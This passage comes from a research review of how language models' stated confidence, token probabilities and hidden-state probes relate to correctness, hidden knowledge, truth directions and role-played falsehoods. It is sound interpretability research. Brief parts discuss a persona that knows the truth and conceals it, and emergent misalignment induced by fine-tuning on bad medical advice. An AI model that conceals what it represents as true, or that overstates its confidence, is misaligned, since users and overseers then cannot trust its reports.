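A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of whether the answer is right, with no separate readiness to commit mixed in. Suppose the model has a noisy estimate for each answer, states it, and withholds every answer below 70%. The stated confidence then predicts perfectly whether the model gives an answer, with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness less well, because some answers above 70% are wrong and some below it are right.

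To test this account, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, the best available guide to correctness. He then subtracted the prediction from the stated confidence, leaving the amount by which the persona was more or less confident than the token probability suggested. He argues that if this remainder were just noise in the report, it should predict neither correctness nor the decision.

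For confidence stated in phrases, what remained after removing the token probability still predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and test, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. When Kumaran instead removed the stated confidence from the token probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

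This is good evidence that the part of the stated confidence not explained by the token probability adds no information about whether the answer is correct. But it doesn't rule out every form of the rival account. For example, two answers could both have a token probability of 0.7, while the model's internal estimates of their correctness are 0.8 and 0.6 because of errors unrelated to the truth. The model would then state 80% and 60%, stand by the first answer and withhold the second. The remainders, +0.1 and −0.1, would predict the decision but carry no information about correctness, as in Kumaran's results.

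The analysis therefore rules out the explanation that noise affects only the stated number. Something must affect both the number and the later decision, but it could be a readiness to commit or a lasting error in the model's estimate of the truth. Either way, part of the number a user sees reflects what the model will do rather than whether it is right.

#### What the hidden states add

Kumaran also examined hidden states in Gemma 4 just after the model's answer, before the request to decide whether to withhold it. One probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two directions were again almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. The decision signal was close to binary, with the hidden states forming two clusters along its direction. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the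 model later withheld.

The comparison between the probe and the model's outputs matters most for whether a model has a better estimate of its correctness than it states. Kumaran combined both forms of stated confidence with the token probability. This combination predicted the model's decision about 0.12 worse than the probe did, but predicted correctness about equally well. In this experiment, the hidden states contained extra information about what the model would do, but none that a simple probe could find about whether it was right.

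Finally, Kumaran tested whether the signal behind stated confidence can influence Gemma 4's decision whether to stand by an answer. To get a direction for stated confidence, he took the average hidden state for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and subtracted the average for the 100 with the lowest. He derived a second direction from the token probability in the same way, then removed the part of each direction that it shared with the other. He added these directions to the model's hidden states as it made the decision.

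Steering the model towards low stated confidence made it withhold more answers. Steering it towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already withheld few answers. Steering along the direction derived from token probability also changed the decision, so the effect isn't specific to stated confidence. Kumaran did not run this test on Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate (a cosine of about 0.80). Steering shows that adding a direction can change a decision, but not that the model normally decides this way.

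#### How stable the stated number is

The link between confidence and commitment is much weaker in some small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, following a plan fixed in advance. They asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with points lost for wrong answers. The three measures should rise and fall together if they reflect one underlying state, but the rank correlation was only 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice, and −0.07 between numbers and the choice. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 87% of cases, yet passed in about a quarter of those cases when they had the option.

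Recent commercial models can also have a usual level of confidence that hardly changes with the answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing the age of an answer's author. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100. Within a model, stated confidence had little or no useful connection with correctness, with a correlation of 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative correlations for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. The task is narrow and unusual, but the results suggest that the difference between "65%" from one assistant and "88%" from another may reflect the assistants' usual confidence levels more than how likely each answer is to be right.

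### Recognising a hard question

A serious objection to probes is that their scores can reach a good AUROC on a test of mixed difficulty just by separating easy questions from hard ones, much as a teacher can predict many wrong answers from the exam paper alone.

This objection applies to the maths results above, because Sarfati and colleagues pooled problems from two competitions, one much harder than the other. It also applies to the probe that uses only the forecasting prompt.

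Ghosh and colleagues provide direct evidence for the objection. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier whose only input was which words the question contained. On factual questions, the probes typically became useful after one or two layers. At that depth, the word-based classifier did at least as well in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set. The best probes from deeper layers beat it in all 11, though picking the best of 21 depths favours the probes. Some of the signal comes from computation in the network, but much of it is already in the wording of the question.

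A stronger test includes the question's difficulty in the comparison. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token, refining the result each time. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a few facts and rules. Kirin used a probe to read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding attempts that had already stated an answer. The probe's AUROC for predicting whether the final answer would be right was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities.

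That lead shrank on 1,164 new questions when Kirin gave the comparison method six facts about each question, such as the prompt's length and the number of steps in the proof:

| What the method uses | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states alone did no better than the token probabilities combined with the six facts. Adding the hidden states to that combination improved the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it isn't certain that they helped. The comparison was slightly unfair to the probe because one of the six facts was which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question. Kirin included that fact because the hidden states contain some information about it.

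But difficulty can't fully explain the probe's results. Kirin also compared a right and a wrong answer to the *same* question, and the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). The token probabilities and facts about the question did so in 52%.

The probe may have detected haste. In most pairs, the wrong attempt stated its final answer earlier than the right one, though usually well after the 48 tokens the probe was given. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the rest. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result. A classifier given only the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens did just as well, at 75%, so the information was available in the text, even if the persona never reported it. Two other tests did not confirm the result. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on school maths problems and 57% on another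 version of the model, and both figures are compatible with guessing.

Even a probe that detects a real error may not predict a wrong answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small chat models multi-step arithmetic problems, each with and without a wrong result inserted at an early step. A probe told the two versions apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. Problem difficulty can't explain this, because the same problems appeared in both versions. But the probe performed close to chance when predicting whether the model would recover or end with a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues had trained it to find the inserted error, so another probe might predict the outcome better. Their result still shows that a network can encode that its context contains an error without this determining whether its final answer is right.

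The objection limits what a high AUROC proves, but these probes can still help someone decide whether to look up an answer by warning them that the model usually gets the question wrong. That warning isn't evidence that the model has detected a mistake in its answer.

### Training the persona to state a better number

Since users of a chat product can't run a probe, Xi and colleagues tried to teach the persona to state the probe's estimate. They had Qwen3-14B answer each trivia question 20 times, scored every answer with the probe, and replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score. In the York example, both the "85%" in the reasoning and the final "85" became 66, and the rest of the reply stayed the same. They used another language model to filter out replies whose tone no longer fitted the number. They then trained the base version of Qwen3-14B to imitate 10,000 of the remaining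 replies.

Here are the results on three sets of questions outside the training material:

| Source of the stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Trained on the share of right answers | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on the probe's score for each reply | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the probe's average score for each question | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The same training without the new numbers left the ECE at 0.522, so the improvement came from the numbers. In a second model, Ministral 3 8B, Xi and colleagues lowered the ECE from 0.634 to 0.140 by training on the probe's score for each reply.

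The probe's score was a better training target than the share of right answers, even though the share more closely estimated the model's accuracy on each training question. Xi and colleagues suggest that the network can learn to reproduce the probe's score from its own hidden states, because the score was computed from them. The share of right answers also reflects variation that the hidden states don't encode. The network can only memorise that variation for each training question, which doesn't help with new ones.

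The last row of the table supports the difficulty objection. Giving every reply to a question the same score worked slightly better than scoring each reply separately. The persona had learned to state how well it does on questions of that kind, and the probe's distinctions between individual replies added nothing useful.

This improvement doesn't require a probe. ConfTuner trains the final number directly on whether the answers were right. In the same comparison, it had an ECE of 0.125, slightly worse than training on the probe's score, but a higher AUROC of 0.815. However, it changed only the final number. Among replies that also mentioned a confidence in their reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% after training on the probe's scores. Successful training shows that a persona can learn to state a better number, but not that the network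 already had an estimate of its own correctness that went unreported.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from such training. They trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The prediction came from a probe trained together with changes to the network, not from the persona's words. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at 0.04 with this probability. After training, the probe's prediction correlated with it at 0.73 on new topics.

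The researchers then compared the predictions with the *consistency* of the model's answers, which measures how far its probability is concentrated on one option, whether or not that option is right. It runs from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities / log(number of options)

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is Glasgow, but the model gives York a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. The consistency is about 0.88, while the correct prediction, which is the probability given to the right answer, is 0.01.

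On new topics in general science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic the order reversed, with 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy. The new arithmetic topics were much closer to the training material than the new medical ones. Models learned to follow consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects. They learned to follow accuracy later, and only for questions similar to their training questions.

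Consistency is a sensible guide for a model that is usually right, since most answers it gives consistently will be correct. It fails on confident misconceptions, where an accurate warning would be most useful. Xi and colleagues found the same weakness when testing their methods on multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe still gave those answers an average score of 0.67, and the newly trained persona was no better at spotting the error. In the experiment by Yax and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted a score below 25%, the level of random guessing, on the medical questions, even when it almost always picked the same wrong option.

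## Knowledge of answers that the model almost never gives

Most of the probes in the previous section estimate whether a model's own answer is right. A low score for York suggests that York is wrong, but it doesn't show that the right answer is Glasgow. Some researchers make a stronger claim, that a network's hidden states can identify the right answer even when the model almost never writes it. If so, neither asking the persona nor sampling a thousand answers would reveal everything the network has learned.

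### Early truth probes

Researchers usually fit a probe to labelled examples, but Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for one that separates true statements from false ones without any labels. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the hidden state at the end of each version, then subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the last word. Finally they searched for a direction that turns the two hidden states into probabilities, p(yes) and p(no), and makes this sum as small as possible:

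(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second rules out the useless solution in which both are always 0.5.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the resulting probe was 71.2% accurate. Accuracy was 67.2% using the models' output probabilities, corrected for favouring one answer, and 83.7% using a probe trained with labels. The method doesn't identify which of its two groups of answers is true, so the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

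They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9% but didn't lower the probe's accuracy. The bad examples had little effect on most of the other models' outputs, so the evidence for this contrast comes from a single model. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that the method assumes truth is the most prominent difference left after the "Yes" and "No" averages are removed, and some other property may be more prominent.

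Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used labeled statements to train a classifier in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. It sorted true statements from false ones with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. It was more reliable than the probability of the sentence, which also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are. But *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) objects that many of the false statements were absurd, such as one about zebras flying. A classifier could reject those because nobody would write them, rather than because they are false.

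In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used a probe's direction to change what a model says. They trained one probe on each attention head of LLaMA 7B (attention heads are the units in a layer that pass information between tokens). The best probe correctly judged 83.3% of held-out question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The researchers then shifted the output of the best heads in the truthful direction while the model wrote. This raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a chat version of LLaMA. Strong shifts made the model less helpful, and the gains on three other tests were smaller.

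Li and colleagues also report a 40-percentage-point gap in accuracy between the probe and LLaMA's written answers. But the probe only had to accept or reject a supplied answer, a task where guessing is right about half the time, whereas LLaMA had to write its own answer.

Liu and colleagues (2023) documented three ways in which probes and outputs disagree, mostly where one or the other was uncertain. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) summarise this result in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, writing that probes are often better calibrated where the outputs are uncertain. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers from a model, and reported that hidden states sometimes encode the right answer when the model writes a wrong one.

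### Knowledge as a ranking

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) argue that a probe can classify single answers well just by detecting uncertainty, since it can reject York without any information about Glasgow. They therefore define knowledge by pairing each right answer to a question with each wrong one. The model's knowledge, according to a given score, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

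Suppose the correct answer is Glasgow and the wrong candidates are York, Liverpool and Edinburgh. The model gives Glasgow a token probability of 0.10, York 0.60, Liverpool 0.25 and Edinburgh 0.05. A probe scores them 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, in the same order. Token probability ranks Glasgow above only one of the three wrong answers, so the model's knowledge score is 1/3. The probe ranks Glasgow above all three, which gives a knowledge score of 1. This score is the AUROC within a single question, except that a tie counts as a loss. It compares answers only within a question, so a probe can't raise it by separating easy questions from hard ones.

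To show hidden knowledge, a score from the hidden states has to beat *every* output score on this measure, averaged over many questions, by more than chance would explain. No study can try every prompt and formula, so Gekhman and colleagues used three output scores: the probability of the answer, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and P(True). They also tried asking the model for a number, but this method did poorly in early tests.

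One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
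| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

By Gekhman and colleagues' definition, the model knows this fact perfectly according to the probe, because the probe ranks the right answers above the wrong ones. Perfect knowledge in this sense is compatible with a lot of doubt. The probe gave both right answers less than a 50% chance of being right, and "Volvo" scored only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

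### Right answers missing from a thousand samples

The study covered the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered about 1,700 questions of four types: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. For each question, the researchers generated one answer by always taking the most probable token and sampled 1,000 more. Another language model graded the answers. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among those generated, so the researchers added it.

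The researchers trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model normally answers correctly. For each question, they gave the probe the model's right answer and a wrong one that they sampled from the model at a high temperature.

The probe measured more knowledge than any output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its lead over the best output score averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative gaps, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. P(True) was the best output score in every combination, and Llama's gap is small because its P(True) did well. Asking a model about a specific answer can therefore reveal some of its knowledge of answers it rarely writes.

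For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. But in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2% if the reference answer must also have a token probability below 0.01.

"Never in 1,000 samples" doesn't mean that the probability is zero. If a right answer has probability p, the chance that 1,000 independent samples all miss it is

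(1 − p)^1000

This is about 5% when p is 0.003, so for any one question the researchers can be 95% confident that the model gives a right answer less than about 0.3% of the time. A right answer with a probability of 0.1% would be missing from 37% of such sets of samples. The limit applies only to the prompt they used, which asked for the answer and no other text.

The persona's answers are sampled from the token probabilities, so both reflect less of the model's knowledge than the probe detects. Someone who distrusted the persona and checked the probability of each answer instead would still miss the right one. The gap is between the hidden states and everything the researchers measured in the output, including the predictor's forecasts.

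The probe was much less useful for finding answers. Always taking the most probable token gave a right answer for 21.2% of the questions. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 samples gave 22.3%, and picking the sample with the best probe score gave 23.7%. The samples contained a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, so for about a fifth of all questions the probe ranked a wrong answer above a right one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have produced some of those right answers by guessing. When the reference answer was added to the candidates, the probe's choice was right for 32.0% of the questions.

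### What a probe can learn from its labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how far a probe has learned a task on its own instead of revealing what the network encodes. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. The network can't encode these arbitrary labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word.

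A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural probe, so the neural probe's high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to check for this problem.

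The hidden-knowledge result is unlikely to come from the probe memorising answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe, kept the test questions out of its training, and removed overlaps between the training and test sets, such as a married couple who appear in both. Training the probe on who wrote 500 books would not teach it who wrote a different one.

A probe can also learn to infer an answer from related information. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) fitted a linear model to hidden states using a few dozen labelled examples. Its estimates of economic statistics were often more accurate than the language model's written answers. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length. But hidden states may encode that a region is rich or rural, and the linear model can learn from the labels how such traits relate to the statistic. It could then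 accurately estimate a number that the network never stored. The study also got good estimates for statistics without any labels of their own, by learning from other statistics, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

Names are harder to infer, though a probe could still use cues such as whether an author's name suits the language of the title. The probe could also have learned to recognize the reference database's wording, because all its right answers in training matched that wording, while its wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. The reference answers that the researchers added later also had the database's wording. A classifier given only the text of each answer would show how much this matters, but the researchers didn't include one in their comparison.

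Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how large such an effect can be. They had small models write conclusions to logic problems and tried to predict which were right. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a classifier that used ten visible features, such as length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which made their errors visible in the text, but short names offer fewer such clues.

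The probe can't have produced the 9% just by scoring probable answers highly. It might have learned to do that, because the right answers in its training data were also the ones the model was most likely to give. But it would then have ranked an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples near the bottom.

The signal also may not be specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) predicted whether each of three models would answer correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another's. A model's own hidden states had no general advantage, only one of about 5% on factual questions where the models differed in whether they answered correctly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the network is recalling stored associations, which also produce some false answers. BMW's association with "B58" is an error of that kind.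 The probe rated BMW low in that one case, but truth probes especially need testing on strong false associations.

### How much the outputs already contain

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, the premises of a logic problem and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were wrong, each because of a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

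A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument absent from its training. But the difference between the model's raw scores for "YES" and "NO" already separated them with an AUROC of 0.887, and was usually larger for valid conclusions. The difference was positive for every conclusion, so the model always answered "YES".

Raising the threshold for "YES" fixes much of this. Villuri and colleagues chose the new threshold using other types of argument, and accuracy rose to 81.0%. Including four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%. The examples removed the bias towards "YES" but hardly changed the ranking. Letting the model reason first raised accuracy to 90.2%, probably because the extra text allowed more computation.

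| Model | AUROC, "YES" against "NO" | AUROC, probe | Probe's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The probe's remaining lead in the larger models is tiny, though probably real. Many of the altered conclusions were implausible in themselves, so some of the probe's success doesn't come from checking the logic. A probe given only the conclusion had an AUROC of 0.817. When the altered conclusion used the same words in different roles, that probe's AUROC fell to 0.592, while the probe that was also given the premises had 0.915.

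This is a strong argument against treating a wrong reply as proof that the network lacks the answer, or a good probe as proof that only hidden states contain it. It casts less doubt on the 40% gap. Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) from the two verdict tokens alone and used it only to rank answers. A constant bias towards "correct" can't change that ranking, and the probe still ranked answers better than P(True) did.

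The kind of task may explain the difference. In the logic problems, the prompt contains everything the model needs, whereas an obscure author's name has to come from the model's weights. Size alone doesn't explain it, because the 8-billion-parameter model in the logic test is about as large as the three models in the factual study. The factual comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while P(True) used one prompt without examples. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding examples greatly improved the calibration of P(True).

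Villuri and colleagues also checked whether chat training causes the bias. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered "YES" nearly every time, while the base version of the 4-billion-parameter model was almost unbiased, so the bias seems to come from the model's small size. They measured only output scores for the base models, so their results can't show whether a probe outperforms those scores by more before or after chat training. Gekhman and colleagues tested only chat models.

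### Recognising an answer and recalling it

In the factual study, the researchers supplied the name "Volvo Buses", and the probe only had to rank it against a limited set of alternatives. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, but that doesn't mean they could have answered the question unaided. To find answers with the probe, someone would have to use it to score every company or author in the world, and a wrong name that the model never sampled might then rank first.

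In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied recall in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without using hidden states. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to where the fact appears and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test whether the model could recall the fact elsewhere, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the article's direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

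By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without written reasoning and 11% to 12% with it.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A model counts as having stored a fact if it usually succeeds on at least one of the two tests with the article, but as able to recall it only if it usually succeeds on all four questions without the article. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test or question, independently of the others. It would appear to have stored 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts and to recall 0.9⁴, or 66%, even though the article made no difference. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but the figures still exaggerate how many facts models have stored but can't recall.

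Other comparisons in the study don't have this problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the questions followed the article's direction and 74% when they reversed it. When Calderon and colleagues gave the models four options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. So the models could often recognise a link between two names even when they couldn't use it to produce the answer.

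Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model can recall only in certain contexts. If a different prompt would bring out the answer, an output score based on that prompt might match the probe. The knowledge would then be hard to reach with the usual question, but not hidden under Gekhman and colleagues' definition.

Written reasoning can help a model reach answers it almost never gives. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 mostly simple factual questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on or off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. With reasoning, the models produced a correct answer at least once for more of the questions, and the share nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on one set. These questions rarely need several steps, so the reasoning must help in some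 way other than breaking them into steps.

To find out how reasoning helps, the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The repeated phrase contains no information about the question, and writing it only once helped less, so the network evidently used the extra computation. Real reasoning raised accuracy further, largely because the model listed related facts that led it to the answer. When some of those facts were false, the answer was more likely to be false.

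Many of the right answers that were missing from 1,000 direct samples might therefore appear if the same models reasoned first. The newer study alone doesn't show this, because it involved other models and no probes. It does extend to larger and closed models the basic finding that a model can recall more than its immediate answers show. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that even models trained to reason don't reason in the best way for recalling facts, and that further training with rewards improves this.

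### Where truth directions stop working

If a network represents truth in one consistent way, a probe trained on statements about cities should also work on arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues tested this on four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes at every layer on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards.

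Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes consistently ranked false statements above true ones when the statements were negated, as in "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Their AUROC on these statements was close to zero. A probe would behave this way if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who tested an early layer only on simple statements would have seen no sign of it.

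Probes trained directly on arithmetic worked only in later layers, as did probes for statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes also carried over less well from one task to another when statements took more steps to check. Telling the model in the prompt to judge whether a statement was correct changed the probe's direction and sometimes helped it carry over to other factual statements. Earlier work cited by Poulis and colleagues found that probes carry over better when trained on more than 40 varied datasets.

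The probe in the hidden-knowledge study had an easier task because its training data included 500 questions of each of the four types it was tested on. Its success on questions about spouses and record labels doesn't show that it could rank treatments for a disease or explanations of a historical event. A probe would be most valuable on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Without known answers, it couldn't be trained on those questions, so its users would have to trust a direction learned from easier ones.

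## What happens inside a model when its character says something false

In the factual tests so far, the assistant's job was to give the right answer. Role-play can require a false one, since a good portrayal of Ptolemy has to say that the Sun orbits the Earth. Researchers can change the character while keeping the network and the claim the same, so role-play is the most direct test of a gap between predictor and persona.

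A character's false statement can have at least three causes. Sometimes the persona doesn't know the truth. Charles Darwin died in 1882, long before anyone knew what DNA does, so a faithful Darwin persona can't use it to explain heredity, although the underlying model could. Sometimes the persona knows the truth and doesn't say it, as when a salesman in a story hides a car's faults. And sometimes further training has changed what the model represents as true, so it can make the false claim without a prompt that sets up a character.

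A truth probe can help detect a change made by training, but it can't distinguish ignorance from concealment. With both Darwin and the salesman, the network may represent the truth while the character omits or denies it. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the hidden fact affects what the character does. The salesman will steer the buyer away from a test drive, but Darwin shouldn't plan an experiment that depends on DNA.

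### Fifteen characters from the past

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play 15 characters. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's was that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. They also collected 120 statements on similar topics that the character would have recognised as false. A probe that tracks only truth should give both sets similar scores.

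The researchers produced the characters in four ways. Two methods changed only the prompt, either by describing the character or by listing up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never name the person. The third, light fine-tuning, trained the network on 300 answers in the character's voice. The fourth, Open Character Training, trained the network to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

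The fifth method produced a changed model rather than a historical figure. It used *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics too.

To read the hidden states, the researchers fitted a linear probe to 1,600 simple statements and scaled it so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They refitted it for every model whose weights had changed. They also tested behaviour in two ways. In one test, they wrote a false claim as the character's own words and replied that many experts disagree. In the other, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depends on the claim.

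| Llama 3.3 70B | Change in truth reading | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Light fine-tuning and the two methods that changed only the prompt barely moved the truth reading. Llama still answered questions about its name, birthplace and era in character every time with a descriptive prompt, 98% of the time after light fine-tuning, and about 50% of the time with the biographical facts. When challenged, the fine-tuned characters gave up most of their false beliefs, often while keeping the character's voice. When a statement was one that is true today, they stood by it 65% of the time.

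After light fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale, while statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. The false beliefs must have started at about 0.38, so even before fine-tuning, this probe rated old scientific errors as less false than ordinary false statements.

The three readings in the table are not fully comparable. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the leaders responsible, not from a character's outdated science. The paper elsewhere gives the 0.12 for Open Character Training as the difference between how far the character's false beliefs moved and how far the matched falsehoods did. That figure also comes from layer 30 of Llama, where the original model's probe could not distinguish simple true statements from false ones in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe could, the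 same difference was 0.20 after Open Character Training and −0.03 after light fine-tuning, so the deeper training still had the larger effect.

Qwen3 8B showed the same order with smaller changes: 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

### Falsehoods that fit the character

Prompting did have one effect on the truth reading. It lowered the probe's raw scores for every kind of statement, but it lowered them least for falsehoods that the character would have believed. At layer 30 of Llama, a descriptive prompt lowered the scores of these statements by 0.91 and those of the matched falsehoods by 1.88, a gap of 0.97. Statements that were true in both periods fell by 1.61, so the general drop says little about truth and probably comes from the change in the surrounding text. At the more reliable layer 56 the gap was 0.86, and it was positive for all 15 characters. (Raw scores have no fixed range, so these numbers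 don't belong on the scale from 0 to 1.)

The gap could mean that the network partly adopts Darwin's view of the aether, or that the probe responds partly to how well a statement fits the text before it. A claim about the aether fits a Victorian naturalist better than an error he would have spotted. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may partly track coherence or likelihood.

Their controls lend some support to this second explanation. In Llama, the gap at layer 30 was 0.88 when they used biographical facts to suggest the character, 0.67 when they used facts about the other characters, and 0.33 when they used encyclopedia-style facts. Much of the effect in Llama therefore doesn't depend on the particular character. In Qwen, however, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

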